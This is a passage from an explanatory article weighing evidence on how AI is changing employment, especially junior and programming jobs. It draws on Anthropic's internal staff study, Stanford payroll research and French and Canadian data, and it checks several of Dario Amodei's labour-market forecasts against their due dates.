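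The May and October 2025 statements also concern different people, since a company can keep the same number of engineers while hiring fewer beginners. Amodei's position is therefore consistent, but it is hard to disprove, because stable employment would fit the early stages and falling employment the later ones. Lichtenberg pointed out another difficulty, which is that markets need time to find uses for cheaper work, and Amodei has repeatedly said that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies.

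### Cherny and the printing press

Cherny thinks programming will become a common skill. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'*, reported that Cherny compared this to the effect of the printing press. Before Gutenberg, Cherny said, about 10% of Europeans could read, and professional scribes did much of the writing. Cheap books eventually spread literacy to nearly everyone. He said that 50 million people used to be able to program and that now everyone in his audience could.

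The comparison to the printing press is less comforting for programmers than for everyone else, because many more people learned to write after the invention of printing, but far fewer earned a living by copying books. Cherny acknowledged that education took a couple of hundred years to catch up and that the press also contributed to religious wars.

His team already hires mostly generalists, Nolan reported in January, because "the model can fill in the details" that specialists used to know.

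### Anthropic's study of its own staff

In October 2026, Anthropic published *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a detailed account of how AI had changed employment at the company. It draws on personnel records, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, calendars, internal messages and interviews with 17 employees. It also uses the scorecards that hiring managers fill in after job interviews, as Dominguez (2026) noted in *The Agent Workforce Kit*.

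Junior employees made up 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the study at length, stresses that these figures are shares, not headcounts. Anthropic tripled in size in a year and was still hiring more technical staff than before.

The number of junior engineers may therefore have grown. Technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of Anthropic's workforce as it hired more people in sales, finance and recruiting. If the company grew from 1,000 employees to 3,000, its technical staff would have risen from 610 to 1,680, and its junior technical staff from about 128 to 235. New graduates would still have found it harder to get in, because the junior share of hires fell by two thirds and Anthropic would have to triple its technical hiring to take on as many juniors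 as before.

There is good evidence that AI caused much of this change. Postings for junior jobs fell especially sharply after December 2025, soon after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. In Anthropic's April 2026 survey of its managers, about one in three machine-learning managers and one in five software managers said AI had reduced their hiring. According to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news article from 华尔街见闻, the number of junior employees also grew more slowly in roles where staff used Claude for more complex work.

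Other causes probably contributed. A famous company with valuable shares can attract experienced people who would not have joined two years earlier, and a company that triples in size needs people who can start without much training. Promotions also reduce the junior share of existing staff, though they can't explain its fall among new hires.

### Six agent hours for each employee hour

By August 2026, agents that employees directed were running six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. The calculation assumes a 40-hour week, so a ratio of six means 240 agent hours per employee each week. It excludes agents that run entirely by themselves.

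Six agent hours are not the same as six hours of human work. A slow agent logs more hours than a fast one for the same task, and an agent that spends all night on a failed approach logs the whole night. Token Runner says that the count excludes any wait of more than 30 minutes for a person's reply. It is unclear whether shorter waits count. If they do, an agent that works for ten minutes and then waits for twenty would log half an hour.

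Code commits per engineer rose to 5.1 times their December 2025 level. Commits are not directly comparable with merged lines of code, which have risen eightfold since 2024. Sales staff also closed more deals per person, and the company processed more contracts.

To separate AI's effect from other changes, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. They tracked each engineer over time to remove permanent differences, such as some engineers always having written more code. The adopters added much more code after they started using agents. Agent-written code was undone or deleted about as often as human-written code, so the extra code was not obviously worse.

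Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that engineers did not adopt agents at random, a weakness their comparison shares with the Microsoft study. They also warn that more code does not necessarily benefit the business.

### Human attention and what managers look for

Anthropic's agents spend much of their time idle. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that waiting for a person took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. Agents wait for instructions, permissions and decisions as well as for review.

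*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists how long an employee would need to read everything their agents produced in a week, at 250 words a minute: 12 hours in marketing, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research, where the total exceeds the 168 hours in a week. Engineers don't need to read it all, since much of it is presumably intermediate work, but they have to decide which parts to read.

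Staff respond by doing more of what the study calls "meta-work", such as building tools to monitor agents or having one agent sort the requests of others. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) described the 22% as a share of employees' time, which would be a much larger change. Meetings also take longer than a year ago, by 20% for the median employee and 16% for technical staff who don't manage anyone.

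Hiring managers now put more weight on judgment and the ability to work independently, and less on technical expertise in a particular field. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a similar reason for hiring more experienced people. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* quotes him saying "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". An experienced researcher once needed a large team to run experiments, but Claude can now do much of that work.

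Hochstein found this "unsurprising and depressing", because senior engineers develop their judgment by working as juniors. A company can avoid the problem by hiring people trained elsewhere, but that can't work for the whole industry. The study acknowledges that Anthropic's measures for its staff, which include share ownership and moves to new roles, don't directly address the slowdown in junior hiring.

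### Why Anthropic may not be typical

Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy. The company is ahead in its use of AI, and its engineers get new models before customers do, so most employers would probably see smaller changes for now.

A company whose sales are rising quickly, as Anthropic's are, can use AI to do more with the people it has and still hire. An insurer with flat sales and the same productivity gain might have no use for the extra software and cut staff instead. Anthropic's experience is therefore better evidence about which skills employers will want than about how many people they will employ.

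Anthropic's next study, *Working with AI* (2026), covered more ordinary businesses. Three of the same researchers conducted 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from leaving jobs empty after people resigned.

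One company cut its planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90%. Another decided it didn't need junior analysts because executives could query its databases themselves with AI. These companies are all Anthropic customers, and Faisal (2026) noted in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose them for variety, so the two-thirds figure can't be applied to the whole economy. Faisal also reported that the reductions were affecting contractors first, especially those abroad. US employment statistics would miss many of those losses.

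### Young workers in the wider economy

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford, who study the records of a large American payroll company. They rank occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do. *No Widespread Displacement*, their August 2026 paper, reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

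The 19% is a relative gap, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs. If employment in both groups started at 100, it might have fallen to 89 for the exposed workers and risen to 110 for their peers. The gap would also be 19% if employment had stayed at 100 for the exposed workers and risen to about 123 for their peers.

France shows a similar pattern in hiring. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Canadian evidence is less supportive, as youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026).

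The Canadian result matters because a general slump in youth hiring can look like an effect of AI. Suppose hiring of young people falls by 20% in exposed jobs and by 15% in others. Someone who looks only at the exposed jobs might blame AI for the whole 20%, when at most five percentage points are specific to those jobs.

Anthropic's economists have reported modest effects. According to TechInformed, their March 2026 study found that young people's hiring into occupations exposed to AI was 14% lower than in 2022, a result they called barely statistically significant. Some of the young people who were not hired may have stayed in their existing jobs, found different work or gone back to school.

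In July, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he did not see a significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Unemployment among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates had not risen relative to other workers. Both this and the Stanford result can be true, because workers in their early twenties are a small part of the labour force. Official figures also count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so they exclude a graduate who gives up looking for a programming job and goes back to university.

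### Programmers

Live in the Future's *Claude Writes 80% of Anthropic's Code* used official data to report that 2.37 million Americans worked in software development and computer design in May 2026, about 4% below the peak of 2.48 million. The figure appears to cover everyone employed in that industry, so it would include accountants and sales staff but leave out programmers at banks and hospitals.

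The fall in job openings was much larger, but most of it came too early for coding agents to have caused it. Postings for software jobs on the recruitment site Indeed more than doubled during the pandemic and peaked in early 2022. They were below their pre-pandemic level by the end of 2023, more than a year before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. Beginners have done especially badly since then. The Miami Herald cited a report by the investment firm SignalFire saying that large technology companies were hiring nearly 50% fewer new graduates than before the pandemic.

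The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of computer programmers, who mainly write code to other people's designs, to fall by 6% between 2024 and 2034. It expects employment of software developers, who also design software, to grow by about 15% over the same period. These projections fit the view that AI replaces coding before design, but the bureau made them before the AI agents of 2026 existed.

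### Interest rates, over-hiring and taxes

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, at about the time that large technology companies were starting to lay off workers because they had hired too many during the pandemic. The US central bank had also begun raising interest rates from near zero that March, and they passed 5% the next year, so startups that depend on investors' money had to slow their hiring.

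A tax change also made programmers more expensive to employ. American companies used to deduct programmers' salaries from their taxable income in the year they paid them, but from 2022 they had to spread the deduction over five years. A startup that earned $1 million and spent it all on programmers could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed tax on $900,000 it had already spent. The newsletter materialtech noted that several large technology companies announced job cuts as the rule was taking effect.

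Studies that measure changes since late 2022 can therefore confuse the effects of AI with those of these other causes. The Stanford researchers partly address this by comparing workers at the same employers. Higher interest rates make a company cut back in general, but they don't obviously make it cut young programmers and keep older ones. They could still do so indirectly, if companies short of money respond by cutting the training of beginners first.

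*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford researchers' first paper, reported a 13% relative decline in employment for young workers in the most exposed jobs. A year later, the decline was 19%. By then interest rates had come down from their peak, and Congress had restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States. If high interest rates and the loss of the deduction were the main causes, the gap should probably have started to close. AI is therefore a likely cause of the more recent widening, although the evidence doesn't show how much of the original gap it explains.

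Layoffs that employers attribute to AI are a poorer guide. Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 such layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people in a typical month.

Even that small number may be too high, because blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting to over-hiring. Futurism reported that former employees of the payments company Block disputed that AI was behind its layoffs and pointed to over-hiring during the pandemic. But the count leaves out jobs that companies decided not to advertise, and the interviews with Anthropic's customers suggest that most of the effect has been on those jobs.

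### Whether the warnings are advertising

When Amodei predicts that AI will replace office workers, he is also telling employers that his product can do expensive work. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) noted that Anthropic has an interest in making its technology look revolutionary to attract users and investors. The timing of the October study raised the same suspicion, because Anthropic was expected to list its shares within weeks. Bot Mutiny relayed a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study.

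Anthropic's staff use this argument to sell Claude Code. At the Fortune conference in June, Cherny advised customers to compare its price with the cost of having an engineer do the same work, not with the price of a $20-a-month coding assistant.

In his first interview with Axios, Amodei said that critics tell AI companies "You're just hyping it up", and that these critics should ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?" That is a reason to prepare for the possibility, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is correct. He gave a better answer when he suggested a "token tax", which he pointed out was against his economic interest. The tax might take 3% of an AI company's revenue each time someone uses a model, but it would cost the company nothing unless a government enacted it.

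Anthropic has also published findings that don't help its marketing. Its head of economics sounded less alarmed than its chief executive, and its employment study found that the company was hiring fewer beginners. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to discount Amodei's unsupported predictions, but it matters much less for the Stanford and French results, which come from people who don't sell Claude.

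### Which forecasts are due

In July 2026, McCrory wrote that he didn't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, at least not because of AI.

| Forecast | When it is due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2025: a company whose code is 90% AI-written usually needs as many engineers | Now, for companies at that level | True so far at Anthropic, which is growing unusually fast |
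| Amodei, January 2026: models might do most or all of a software engineer's work | 20 July 2026 to 20 January 2027 | Probably not true yet |
| McCrory, July 2026: no noticeable rise in unemployment because of AI | July 2027 | On course |
| Amodei, May 2025: unemployment could reach 10% to 20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | 4.0% in November |
| Amodei, May 2025: AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs | May 2026 to May 2030 | Far from true |

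The January forecast has about six weeks left. Claude writes most of the code at Anthropic and does much of the reviewing, so someone who counts tasks could argue that it already does "most" of the job. But Amodei said "end to end", and people at Anthropic still choose what to build, agree on the plan and answer for the result. As of August, the company had not rated any of its AI research and development work as fully autonomous. Amodei also said only that this "might" happen, so a missed deadline would not prove him wrong.

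Amodei's unemployment forecast can't be proved wrong until May 2030. The earliest date in its range has passed without any sign of the predicted rise, so the fast version of the forecast was wrong, but this tells us little about the slow one. Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's researchers had found a massive difference between the work people were using AI for and the work it could do. Employers may gradually use AI for more of that work, or many may do so at once in the next recession.

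Amodei did not say whether a job that a company never advertises counts as wiped out by AI, so the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs would be harder to recognise than an unemployment rate of 10%.
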